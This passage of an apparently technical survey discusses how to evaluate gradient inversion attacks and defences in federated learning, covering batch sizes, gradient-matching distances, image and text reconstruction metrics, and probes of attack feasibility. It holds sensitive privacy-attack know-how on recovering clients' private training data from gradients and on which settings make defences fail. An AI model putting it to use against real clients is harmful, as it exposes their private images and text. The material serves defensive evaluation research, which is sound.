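Single examples also can't test SVDefense's central feature, stronger protection for clients whose data is dominated by a few classes, because a batch of one always has exactly one class. Luo and colleagues studied class imbalance separately, with 128 batches of ten MNIST digits at each level of imbalance, and found that less balanced batches leaked more. This seems to conflict with the earlier CIFAR-10 result that repeated labels make images harder to recover. Handwritten digits of the same class look alike, so a blend of several may score well without matching any one of them, but Luo and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

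### When the undefended attack already fails

Testing only large batches causes the opposite error. If the attack recovers nothing from an undefended client, it will also recover nothing from a defended one, and all the defences will look equally good.

Ren and Zhang's ImageNet results come close to this for some attacks. They trained with batches of 16 and give no separate batch size for the attacks. Without a defence, Inverting Gradients has an SSIM of 0.096 and Zhu and colleagues' 2019 attack has 0.109, where 1 is a perfect copy. With weak noise, the 2019 attack's score rises to 0.170. Noise doesn't give the attacker more information about the image, so the rise probably reflects variation among failed reconstructions. CI-Net, an attack that uses a generative network, scores 0.653 without a defence and 0.109 against 90% pruning, so its results can still be used to distinguish between the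 defences. High resolution may have weakened the other attacks as much as batch size did, and without single-image results we can't tell which mattered more.

The batch size at which an attack fails also depends on the attack. On batches of four CIFAR-10 images, Badiya and colleagues got only 12.10 decibels from ordinary GIAS, about what a plain image would score, but nearly nine decibels more from their version with a modified model. Comparing defences at batch size 4 would therefore show little with ordinary GIAS but could be informative with the modified version.

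Huang and colleagues conclude that batches smaller than 32 are unsafe, but their results don't show that 32 is safe. It was the largest size they tested, and the attack still worked there, with the same undefended leakage as at 16. The best-recovered image at 32 had an LPIPS of 0.18, about the same as the average for images attacked one at a time, so an average over the batch can hide one badly exposed image.

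### Counting the examples behind an update

"Batch size" usually means the number of examples in one training step. The update that the server sees may combine many more, depending on how many steps the client takes and whether secure aggregation adds up several clients' updates. Some examples:

| What the server sees | Different examples | Gradients combined | All computed on the same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
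| One step on a batch of 16 | 16 | 1 | Yes |
| Ten steps on new batches of 4 | 40 | 10 | No |
| Five passes over 10 examples, one at a time | 10 | 50 | No |
| The sum of ten clients' single steps on batches of 32 | 320 | 10 | Yes |

The summed update in the last row is equivalent to the update from one batch of 320, apart from differences in BatchNorm statistics, but this equivalence doesn't hold for several local steps because the model changes after each step. Repeated passes over the same data add no new examples, so multiplying the batch size by the number of steps can overstate how many images the attacker has to recover.

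*ARES* (2026), which proposes an attack based on recovering activations, reports the two sizes separately. It tests quantisation, pruning and noise on batches of 32 ImageNet pictures, and secure aggregation on global batches of 320 and 640. But its comparison with earlier attacks gives the PSNR of a single sample for one attack, Fishing, and the average over the whole batch for the others. A method that recovers one image well and ignores the rest would score higher on the single-sample measure.

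### Batch sizes in recent papers

*A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes HyperFL++, a defence in which clients share only the parameters of a second network, which generates part of the model. The leakage tests attacked 50 images one at a time, but in the main accuracy tests, clients trained for five passes with batches of 50 or 100. If 20 clients divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images evenly, each client's update would combine 250 steps on 2,500 images at batch size 50. The leakage scores were therefore measured on a far easier target than the updates sent in training.

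HyperFL++, SVDefense, NODE and the 2024 benchmark FEDLAD all report how well Inverting Gradients does on CIFAR-10 without a defence:

| Evaluation | Batch size | Model | Undefended SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVDefense, Luo and colleagues | 1 | ResNet-18 | 0.841 |
| HyperFL++, Guo and colleagues | 1 | Small convolutional network | 0.642 |
| FEDLAD, Baglin and colleagues | 8 | LeNet | 0.041 |
| NODE, Ren and Zhang | 16 (training) | ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations | 0.470 |

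The scores don't vary consistently with batch size. The same attack does far better in the NODE tests than in FEDLAD's, although the NODE batches were twice as large. Even the two single-image evaluations differ by 0.2. Readers therefore need more than the batch size to compare defences across papers.

The results for pruning differ even more. Pruning lowers SSIM only from 0.841 to 0.692 in Luo and colleagues' tests, whereas 90% pruning lowers it from 0.470 to 0.037 in Ren and Zhang's. Batch size may explain part of this difference, but how much is unclear because Luo and colleagues' attacker also knew which entries the client had pruned and adjusted the attack to account for this. Ren and Zhang describe no such adjustment. In a separate test on MNIST digits, the adjustment alone raised the attack's PSNR against 90% pruning from 12.9 to 36.1 decibels, so it may explain much of the gap.

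### Choosing the range

A comparison should report several batch sizes, starting at 1 and increasing until the attack fails even without a defence. Sizes of 1, 4, 16 and 64 would be a reasonable start. The attack has failed when its reconstructions score no better than images produced without the gradient, such as a plain image in the dataset's average colour. The range should also include the batch size that the client uses in training. If the attack fails at that size without a defence, the result matters to the client but can't be used to rank defences.

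The model should stay the same while the batch size changes. Baglin and colleagues found that GradInversion did unusually well at a batch size of 8. They suggest that the model reached a stage with smaller gradients sooner when trained with batches of 8, and that their version of the attack works better at that stage. If so, changing the batch size also changed the model under attack. An evaluator can avoid this by saving one model and attacking it at every batch size.

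Evaluators should also retune the attack at each batch size and test the same number of batches, not the same number of images. Bouros and Liavas used five batches at every size, which is consistent but few. They also separate cases where the attacker knows the batch size from cases where the attacker must estimate it, because the estimate determines how many images their attack tries to rebuild.

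A paper should report recovery quality at each batch size, both on average and for the best-recovered image. If the ranking of two defences changes as the batch grows, the paper should give each ranking and the batch sizes where it holds. A defence that ranks first when results are averaged over batch sizes might be the wrong choice for a client whose batch size is known.

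## Which distance should the attack minimise, and which should the evaluator report?

The attack minimises a gradient-matching distance, which the attacker can calculate without the private data. The evaluator reports a reconstruction metric, which scores the attack's output against the originals and so can only be calculated by someone who holds them. A poor gradient distance weakens the attack, and a poor reconstruction metric misrepresents what the attack recovered.

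### Matching the gradients

Let $a$ be the gradient of the attacker's guess and $g$ the gradient that the client sent. The two usual gradient-matching distances are

$$D_{\text{Euc}}(a,g) = \|a-g\|_2^2 \qquad\qquad D_{\cos}(a,g) = 1-\frac{\langle a,g\rangle}{\|a\|_2\,\|g\|_2}$$

Geiping and colleagues chose the cosine distance because a gradient's length mainly reflects how well the model fits an example, while its direction can carry much more information about the example. Minimising the cosine distance is the same as scaling both gradients to length 1 and minimising the Euclidean distance between them.

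Suppose the true gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the client multiplies it by 0.1, sending $(0.3, 0.4)$. If the attacker guesses the private image exactly, the guess's gradient is $(3, 4)$. Its cosine distance from the sent gradient is $1 - 2.5/(5 \times 0.5) = 0$, so the correct image is still a perfect match. The squared Euclidean distance is $2.7^2 + 3.6^2 = 20.25$, or 81% of the true gradient's squared length. An attack that minimises the Euclidean distance will therefore rank a wrong image above the correct one if the wrong image's gradient is about a tenth as long.

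Learning rate perturbation is a defence of this kind. The client trains with a random learning rate and keeps it secret, so the server can work out the gradient only up to an unknown factor. Luo and colleagues tested it against the 2019 Euclidean attack, with a client rate of 0.1 and an attacker who assumed 0.2. The attack reached only 12.9 decibels, but it reached 31.2 when it could adjust the learning rate along with the image. They note that the defence was already known to fail against Inverting Gradients, which uses the cosine distance. The defence would therefore rank highly in a comparison that used the 2019 attack and near the bottom in one that used Inverting Gradients.

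Fitting the unknown factor helps because it turns the Euclidean distance into a comparison of directions. If the attacker multiplies $a$ by the best positive factor $s$, and the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the remaining distance is

$$\min_{s>0}\|s\,a-g\|_2^2 = \|g\|_2^2\,\big(1-\cos^2\theta\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. When the client takes several local steps, a random learning rate does slightly more than rescale the update, because it also changes the models on which the client computes its later gradients.

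The cosine distance isn't always the better choice. The Euclidean attack did far better on the untrained LeNet in Geiping and colleagues' own tests, although those tests also changed the optimiser and the prior, so they don't isolate the effect of the distance. *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2021) offers a principle for choosing. Ignoring a tolerance for small errors, the best possible attacker looks for the image that maximises $\log p(\tilde g \mid x) + \log p(x)$, where $\tilde g$ is the gradient after the defence. The first term is the log-probability of seeing $\tilde g$ if $x$ were the private image, and the second is the image prior. If the defence adds Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$, the first term is

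$$\log p(\tilde g\mid x) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta L(x,y)-\tilde g\big\|_2^2 + \text{constant}$$

so the Euclidean distance is the right one for Gaussian noise. The same calculation for Laplace noise, which produces large values more often, gives the sum of absolute differences instead.

The best distance therefore depends on the defence. An evaluator who uses the same distance for every defence attacks some of them with an unsuitable one. It is fairer to try several distances against each defence and report the strongest attack result. The evaluator can also tune the weight of each layer, as Valadi and colleagues do, because layers with large gradients otherwise dominate a cosine taken over the whole network.

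Changing the distance measure helps an attack less when the defence changes the gradient's direction. Ren and Zhang varied the cosine similarity between the true gradient and the one their NODE defence sends. At a similarity of 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees, even the correct image's gradient is at a cosine distance of 0.9 from the one sent. The generative attack CI-Net reached an SSIM of only 0.079 at this setting.

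### Comparing the images

For an original image $x$ and a reconstruction $\hat x$, each with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}\mathrm{MSE}$$

MSE and PSNR both compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same position. If a reconstruction is perfect except that every pixel is 0.2 too bright, its MSE is 0.04 and its PSNR is 14.0 decibels. The picture is still easy to recognise, but a plain image in the average colour of CIFAR-10 scores almost as high, at about 12 decibels. Small shifts can lower the score even more. If a one-pixel chequerboard of black and white is moved sideways by one pixel, the error is the largest possible and the PSNR is zero.

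Shifts like this occur in real attacks. In Geiping and colleagues' reconstructions from trained ImageNet networks, few objects kept their original position, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. They attribute this to data augmentation, meaning training the network on altered copies of its images. It may also help explain why their trained ResNet's reconstructions on CIFAR-10 looked better than expected from their PSNR.

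SSIM compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. In each window,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat x}+C_1)\,(2\sigma_{x\hat x}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat x}^2+C_1)\,(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat x}^2+C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{x\hat x}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Scores run from −1 to 1. *Differential Privacy* (2025), an article on gradient leakage, prefers SSIM to MSE because it is closer to how people see images.

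SSIM handles the brightened picture better than PSNR does. Adding 0.2 to every pixel leaves the variances and the covariance unchanged, so only the change in the mean lowers the score. A window whose mean rises from 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.92, but a dark one whose mean rises from 0.1 to 0.3 scores only 0.60. SSIM can also be high when the attack has recovered nothing. A blank black image scores 1 in every window where the original is also black, which is most of a typical image of a handwritten digit. Valadi and colleagues point out that matching the overall colour raises SSIM too.

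LPIPS runs both images through a trained network and compares the features at several layers:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS} = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot\big(\phi_l(x)_{hw}-\phi_l(\hat x)_{hw}\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_l(x)_{hw}$ is the feature vector at position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, scaled to unit length. $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and the weights $w_l$ come from people's judgements of which images look alike. LPIPS tolerates small shifts and changes in brightness better than PSNR. But its value depends on the network used to compute it, so scores from different networks aren't comparable, and papers often don't name the one they used. LPIPS also doesn't measure whether two faces belong to the same person.

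These metrics can rank defences differently. On CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.635 for Outpost and 0.587 for their own SVDefense, which makes Outpost the best of the ten defences they tested by that metric. By PSNR and SSIM, SVDefense comes first and Outpost fifth. They write that SVDefense performed best in every application, but on CIFAR-10 this is true for three of their four metrics.

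Their results for a vision transformer on ImageNet conflict more sharply. Compared with no defence, Gaussian noise raised PSNR from 11.5 to 11.7 decibels, which suggests slightly more leakage. But it also lowered SSIM from 0.49 to 0.28 and raised LPIPS from 0.35 to 0.66, which both suggest much less leakage. When PSNR is this low, a small difference in it is weak evidence about what a person could see.

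### Averages and worst cases

Averaging can also change a ranking. Suppose one reconstruction scores 30 decibels and another scores 10, so their average PSNR is 20. Their errors are 0.001 and 0.1, which average 0.0505, equivalent to a PSNR of about 13 decibels. The average PSNR is never lower than the PSNR of the average error, and the gap grows as the scores spread out.

This happens in Luo and colleagues' results on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. With CENSOR, the mean error rises from 0.0003 to 0.0017, so the defence seems to help, but the mean PSNR also rises, from 36.9 to 40.8 decibels, so it seems to make leakage worse. A mean error of 0.0017 corresponds to only 27.7 decibels. Most likely, the attack rebuilt many images almost perfectly under CENSOR, which raised the mean PSNR, and a few badly, which raised the mean error.

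The same table gives PRECODE an infinite PSNR on both image datasets. Luo and colleagues explain that this indicates an error close to zero, but a single image with exactly zero error makes the average infinite. Reporting the median or capping PSNR at a stated value would avoid the problem.

An average doesn't show how badly the most exposed person fares. If one client's ten images are all recovered at 12 decibels, and another's are recovered with nine at 10 and one at 30, the mean PSNR is the same, but only the second client has lost a private picture. A paper can instead report the share of images that the attack recovered, as *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) does. Its attack reconstructed more than 15% of the images even under the stronger settings of the noise and pruning defences it was tested against. This share depends on what score counts as a reconstruction, so a paper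 has to state the threshold and ideally report the share at several.

The score of the best-recovered image tends to improve as the evaluator attacks more images, because each one is another chance of a good result. An evaluator comparing worst cases should therefore use the same images for every defence, and should look at the best-scoring reconstruction to check that its score isn't an artefact of the metric.

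### Do the scores agree with people?

Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of these metrics against human judgement in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*. They used five datasets: CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and Imagenette for everyday objects, CelebA for faces, and Stanford Dogs for breeds. For each dataset they attacked 14 classifiers, some trained with defences such as noise or pruning. Their main attack was Inverting Gradients, and they ran three others on CIFAR-100.

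Five people judged each reconstruction, with the result decided by majority. For everyday objects, they chose a class from a shortlist that included the right answer, or said they couldn't tell. The image counted as leaked if they gave the reconstruction the same class as the original. For faces and dogs, they saw the original beside a reconstruction and said whether both showed the same person or breed. Sun and colleagues then ranked the classifiers by the share of leaked images and compared that ranking with the one each metric produced.

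Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when there is no relation and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table leaves out the minus signs, which appear only because a lower MSE, LPIPS, FID or SemSim means more leakage. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images instead of individual pairs. SemSim is their own metric.

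| Dataset | PSNR | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Without ties, a correlation of $\tau$ means that the metric and people rank a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs of classifiers in the same order. On CIFAR-100, this fraction is about 65% for SSIM, 70% for LPIPS, 78% for FID and 86% for SemSim, compared with 50% for guessing.

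The CIFAR-100 values for SSIM, LPIPS and FID that Sun and colleagues highlight in their main text don't hold across datasets. Of the older metrics, FID matches people's judgements best on CIFAR-100 and worst on Caltech-101 and CelebA. PSNR, the crudest metric apart from MSE, matches them better than LPIPS does on three of the five datasets. PSNR and MSE always rank reconstructions of the same original in the same order, so the differences between their results presumably come from averaging.

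Fourteen classifiers is a small sample for this kind of comparison. Even a metric unrelated to human judgement would typically have a correlation about 0.2 away from zero, so the gap between 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS could easily be chance. The table may also contain errors. The MSE correlation is 0.5525 on three datasets, and three of the Caltech-101 values are exact multiples of 1/45. Ten classifiers form 45 pairs, so that row may cover only ten. The evidence is good that the older metrics are unreliable guides to human judgement, but it is too weak to show which of them is best.

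### A metric trained on human judgements

SemSim is a network that Sun and colleagues trained on these judgements. Each training example has an original image $x$, a reconstruction $x^+$ that people recognised and another, $x^-$, that they didn't. The loss is

$$\max\{\,d(x,x^+)-d(x,x^-)+1,\;0\,\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two images' features. Training pulls recognisable reconstructions towards the original and pushes the others away, until the gap is at least 1. The SemSim score of a new reconstruction is its feature distance from the original, so a lower score means more leakage.

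Sun and colleagues tested SemSim on each dataset in the table after training it on the other four, and it still had the highest correlation on all five. On CIFAR-100, its correlation was 0.73 to 0.75 for attacks it hadn't seen in training, while no older metric exceeded 0.54. SemSim beat PSNR and FID even when trained on only 50 originals, with 14 reconstructions of each.

But SemSim has to be trained on reconstructions that people have labelled, and Sun and colleagues warn that it may do worse on images very unlike its training data. This matters when others use it for different kinds of images. *Enabling Privacy-Aware AI-Based Ergonomic Analysis* (2025), for instance, prefers SemSim for scoring obscured video of factory workers, which looks quite different from the output of a gradient inversion attack.

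The human labels also limit what SemSim measures. On the object datasets, a reconstruction counts as a leak if people can name its class. In federated learning, the server can often infer the class from the gradient, so a blurry but recognisable image of a truck may reveal nothing new. A high correlation with these labels is good evidence about recognisability, but weaker evidence about whether the attack recovered the private image.

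### A sharp picture of the wrong image

This distinction matters most for attacks that search inside an image generator. Li and colleagues report that GGL recovers high-resolution images under defences that stop all the earlier attacks they tried, but GGL also returned plausible pictures of the right class when Guo and colleagues gave it random noise instead of a gradient. Geiping and colleagues noticed a similar effect in attacks without a generator, where trained networks shifted reconstructions towards typical features of the class, such as bluer feathers on a capercaillie.

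FID is especially unsuitable here. It summarises the features of each set of images by a mean $m$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and compares the two summaries:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1-m_2\|_2^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

FID does not compare each reconstruction with its own original, so an attack that returned a hundred realistic images of other people could score well without exposing anyone in the private set.

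An evaluator could instead use a classifier to score the reconstructions. Sun and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 and compared the resulting rankings of the models with human rankings. The correlation was 0.70 for a classifier with 82% accuracy and 0.50 for one with 65% accuracy. This approach also needs a classifier trained on the relevant categories.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found a more serious problem with using classifiers as judges. They studied model inversion, which reconstructs examples from a finished model instead of a gradient. Researchers in that field usually count an attack on a person as successful if a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, recognises that person in the result. Ho and colleagues rechecked 27 set-ups with Gemini 2.0, a multimodal language model. They showed it each reconstruction beside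 four real photographs of the target and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person (or, in one dataset, the same breed of dog).

In one set-up, the classifier accepted 91% of the reconstructions and Gemini accepted 28%. In another, where the generator was trained on faces in works of art, the classifier accepted 73% and Gemini 2%. The classifier accepted up to 99% of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected. Leniency alone doesn't explain this. When Ho and colleagues tested one classifier on ordinary photographs of other people, it misclassified fewer than 1% as the target, compared with 89% of the rejected reconstructions. The attack had found images that the model under attack misclassifies, and the evaluating classifier misclassified them too because it had learned the same task from the same data.

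Gemini recognised 94% of real pairs showing the same person and wrongly matched 4% of pairs showing different people, so the false-positive rates are estimates. The results also don't transfer directly to gradient inversion, where the attack tries to match a gradient instead of raising the model's confidence in a class. Still, an evaluator shouldn't use a classifier trained on the private data as the only judge of a generator-based attack.

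A simple check is whether the reconstruction is closer to the private image than to other images of the same class. With nine other images, an attack that recovers only the class would produce a reconstruction closest to the private image about 10% of the time.

### Pairing reconstructions with originals

A batch's gradient doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so the attack may return the right images in the wrong order. The evaluator has to pair them with the originals before scoring, and the method of pairing affects the result. Suppose an attack on a batch of two images, A and B, gives these mean squared errors:

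| | Original A | Original B |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Reconstruction 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

If the evaluator compares each reconstruction with its nearest original, both are matched with A and the mean error is 0.015 (18.2 decibels). The best one-to-one pairing matches reconstruction 1 with B and reconstruction 2 with A, and the mean error is 0.055 (12.6 decibels). Keeping the order in which the attack returned them gives 0.065 (11.9 decibels). The attack is the same in all three cases, and it recovered A twice and B not at all.

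In *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) match each reconstruction to its nearest original but also report coverage, the share of originals that are nearest to at least one reconstruction. In the example, coverage is 50%, which reveals the duplicate.

Their results show why coverage is needed. When they ran the 2019 gradient attack on CelebA, its reconstructions had a PSNR of about 11 decibels and a coverage of only 2% to 4%, because nearly all of them were closest to the same few photographs. This is probably because noisy, greyish images have the smallest pixel error against the originals with the least contrast. When SSIM was the measure, coverage was 43% to 52%, so even the nearest original depends on the metric.

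Nearest-match scores also improve as the number of originals grows. Wen and colleagues tested PLGMI, a generator-based attack on finished models, with training sets of 1,000 to 20,000 photographs of 1,000 people. The average SSIM rose from 0.110 with the smallest set to 0.161 with the largest, but with the largest set each reconstruction could match any of about 20 photographs of the right person instead of just one. When they asked GPT-4o which of six reconstructions looked most like a given original, the reconstruction from the smallest set won the majority vote for 325 of the 1,000 originals, and the one from the largest set won for 68.

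For ordinary batches, the safest default is to pair reconstructions one-to-one with originals so that the total error is as small as possible. The evaluator should use the same pairing rule for every defence and discard reconstructions only on the basis of information an attacker would also have. To test whether a particular person is exposed, the evaluator can instead find the reconstruction closest to each original, as Feng and colleagues do for sentences, but should score unrelated examples in the same way for comparison.

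### Measures for text

Text metrics differ mainly in how much they depend on word order. If the private sentence is "the dog bit the man" and the reconstruction is "the man bit the dog", all five words match, so a single-word score is 100%. Three of the four pairs of adjacent words match, which gives 75%. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both sentences, gives 60%. An exact-match score is zero.

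The choice matters because attacks on language models tend to recover words more easily than their order. Feng and colleagues explain that the part of the input representing a word's identity outweighs the part representing its position. A single-word score may therefore be enough to test whether a patient's diagnosis leaked, but not whether the attack recovered who did what to whom.

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) measures exact recovery. Its attack recovered 100 of 128 text sequences word for word, with or without gradient clipping, but none at any tested level of Gaussian noise. The clipping result is strong evidence against clipping as a defence. The noise result doesn't show that noise keeps the content private, because a sequence with one wrong word counts the same as gibberish. Reporting word overlap as well would distinguish nearly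 correct sequences from gibberish.

Scores for similar meaning have the opposite weakness. Wen and colleagues tested an attack that rebuilds text from its embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. On film reviews, the rebuilt text had a semantic similarity of about 0.5 to the originals but a BLEU score, which measures matching phrases, of only 0.01. Two unrelated film reviews are already somewhat similar, so 0.5 means little unless the report also gives the typical score for unrelated reviews.

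### Choosing a metric for the privacy question

Recent papers have moved away from pixel error. *DRAG* (2025), an attack that rebuilds images from a network's internal features, replaces MSE and PSNR with LPIPS, multi-scale SSIM and the similarity of features from another network, DINO. The survey *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists two metrics designed for leakage in federated learning, Absolute Variation Distance and Relative Data Leakage Value. But more metrics don't settle what counts as a leak. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) shows rebuilt images that score as failures on at least one metric but that a person would find clearly similar to the originals. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

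A reconstruction can also leak private information when its image quality is poor. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) uses blurry, low-quality reconstructions to work out which objects a private image contains and how they are related. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attacks agents that learn to navigate, and reports how often the attacker correctly infers the agent's action alongside the usual image metrics. *Unsafe2Safe* (2026), on anonymising photographs, scores face similarity, readable text and apparent race separately.

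An evaluator should therefore decide what the client needs to keep private before choosing a metric:

| What the client wants to know | Suitable measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker recover this exact image? | PSNR and SSIM after one-to-one pairing, with the share of images above a threshold | Shifts and brightness changes lower the scores |
| Could a person recognise what it shows? | Human judgements, or SemSim or LPIPS as a substitute | The attacker may already know the class |
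| Could someone identify the person? | A face-matching system or human judges, tested on pairs of different people too | A judge trained on the private data |
| Can the attacker read text in the image? | Overlap between the text read from the original and from the reconstruction | Errors by the text reader |
| Does one particular fact leak? | How often the attacker infers it correctly | The attacker may guess it without the gradient |
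| Can the attacker recover a private sentence? | Exact matches together with word and phrase overlap | Common words match by chance |

FID isn't in the table because it can't be used to answer any of these questions. The evaluator should choose the metric before running the attacks. The four metrics disagree and each can be averaged in two ways, so someone who chooses afterwards can often find a combination that ranks a favoured defence first.

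## Did the defence work, or did the attack fail?

When an attack fails to reconstruct an image from a defended gradient, the defence may have removed the information that identifies the image, or the attack's search may have missed it. The client is safe only if the information is gone, because a better attack could find what this one missed. Even if the same attack works well on undefended gradients, its search may still have failed here, since a defence can make the search harder without removing any information.

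An attack can recover far less than the gradient contains. *SPEAR* compares its own attack with Inverting Gradients on fully connected networks, using batches of ImageNet pictures. Inverting Gradients was given the labels and reached 19.6 decibels in 18 minutes per batch. SPEAR reached 124.2 decibels in two minutes without the labels, recovering the pictures exactly apart from rounding. An evaluator who had only Inverting Gradients would have seen a rough likeness and might have concluded that the gradient held little more.

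SPEAR's failures also came from its search. On a network 200 neurons wide, it recovered 99% of batches of 20 but only 63% of batches of 24, because more of the larger batches needed over two billion random draws, the experiment's limit. *SPEAR++* replaces the random draws with an optimisation that looks for the sparsest error signals. On layers of 4,000 neurons, it recovered all 100 batches of 150 images. When only the attacker's loss function was changed, to a smoothed version of the same objective, it recovered none of them, although the gradients were equally informative.

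An evaluator has the private image, so they can quickly compare the attack's objective value for that image with its value for the reconstruction. If the private image has the lower value, the optimiser missed a better solution. If the reconstruction's value is as low or lower, optimising the same objective for longer is unlikely to help, and the attacker needs a different objective or prior.

### The feasibility probe

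Valadi and colleagues developed a more thorough test, the target-interpolation feasibility probe. It checks whether an attack that starts from noise would have any reason to move towards the private image. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a noise image $x_0$ and define a straight path from it to the true image $x^*$, with points $x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\,x^*$.
2. At a point on the path, take a short step towards the true image and record how far the attack's objective falls.
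3. Return to the same point, take ten steps of the same length in random directions, and record the largest fall.
4. Mark the point as non-specific if the best random step lowers the objective more than the step towards the image does.
5. Repeat at other points and with ten different noise images. The share of non-specific results between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.9$ is the non-specificity rate, $\nu$.

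The comparison with random directions is necessary because the objective may fall along the path only because the noise is disappearing. Valadi and colleagues also leave out the image prior, since it would reward removing noise on the way to any picture. They use smooth patterns as their random directions because pixel-level noise would be too easy to beat.

A rate near 0 means that the objective favours the private image over the random alternatives. If it had no preference, the rate would be about 0.91, because the step towards the image would be the best of the eleven only one time in eleven. This value depends on the number of random directions, so rates from probes that use different numbers of directions aren't comparable.

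Valadi and colleagues ran the probe on their three object detectors:

| Detector | $\nu$, training mode | $\nu$, inference mode | Full attack in inference mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 | Faint outline |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | Failed |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | Failed |

In training mode, all three rates are close to 0.91, and the full attacks failed on all three. For YOLOv8-nano, the step towards the image raised the objective at 52% of the points. In inference mode, the attack failed on both RetinaNet and DETR, but the probe gave different results for the two. Steps towards the true image begin to lower RetinaNet's objective once the guess is about 70% of the way there, so an attacker with a good enough starting picture might succeed.

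Du and colleagues had earlier proposed a diagnostic that measures how smoothly the gradient changes in a small region around the true image. Such a local measure can mislead, as with RetinaNet, because an attack that starts from noise may not reach that region, even if conditions there are favourable.

The probe takes about 4,000 forward and backward passes through the model in total. One attack run takes around 10,000 iterations, or around 100,000 with a search for good settings, and each iteration takes more computation than a pass. An evaluator could therefore run the probe on every defence at every strength, although Valadi and colleagues ran it only on undefended models.

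### What the probe leaves open

An attack can fail even when the rate is low. On classifiers adapted to CIFAR-10, the rate was 0.01 for ConvNeXt-T and 0.09 for ViT-B/16, about the same as for the two Swin models, but the attack worked only on the Swin models. Valadi and colleagues therefore treat a low rate as necessary but not sufficient for reconstruction. The evidence that it is necessary is an empirical pattern across the models they tested.

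Valadi and colleagues investigated the resistant models by starting the full attack from the private image mixed with varying amounts of noise. On the Swin models, the attack recovered the image from any starting point. On the other three, the result depended on how close the starting point was to the private image. For MaxViT-T, LPIPS rose from 0.014 when the attack started at the true image to 0.131 when it started from pure noise. This is consistent with an objective that many different images satisfy about equally well, so that the search need not end at the right one, but they acknowledge that it doesn't prove this explanation.

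The probe also stops working at high resolution. On 224 × 224 images the rate was zero for every model, including those that resisted the attack, because the random directions were too weak to affect the result.

A high rate shows only that one objective gives the optimiser nothing to follow. The gradient may still contain the information. SPEAR recovers images without matching gradients, so it could succeed even when the rate is high. A defence that raises the rate from near 0 to 0.91 has defeated that objective, but an attacker who knows the defence may be able to choose another.

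### Failures caused by rounding

The attack on YOLOv8-nano in inference mode worked only in double precision. The cosine distance is zero at the true image and varied by only about $10^{-10}$ along the path, so every cosine similarity on the path lies between 0.9999999999 and 1. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, hundreds of times the width of that range, so the computer can't use this distance to tell noise from the private image. Double-precision numbers near 1 are about $10^{-16}$ apart, so around a million distinct values fit in the same range.

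The single-precision gradient may still have contained the information. For small angles, the cosine distance is about half the square of the angle, so a distance of $10^{-10}$ corresponds to an angle of about $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$. That is over two hundred times the rounding error of a single gradient entry. The attack loses the difference when it subtracts a number very close to 1 from 1. Scaling both gradients to length 1 and subtracting them entry by entry would probably keep much of that difference, even in single precision.

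A defence that shrinks differences between gradients could cause the same problem, and evaluators could mistake the attack's failure for protection. Evaluators should therefore rerun at least some failed attacks in double precision. The YOLOv8-nano model had random starting weights, so it is unclear how often trained models have such a narrow range.

### Tuning the attack for each defence

Huang and colleagues searched for the best total variation penalty weight separately for each defence, and the results ranged from 0.01 to 0.1. A single shared weight would have weakened the attack on some defences and made them look safer.

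For Gaussian noise, it is possible to calculate how the best weight should change. If the noise has scale $\sigma$ and the attacker's prior assigns an image the probability $p(x)$, the best attacker minimises

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta L(x,y)-\tilde g\big\|_2^2 \;-\; 2\sigma^2 \log p(x)$$

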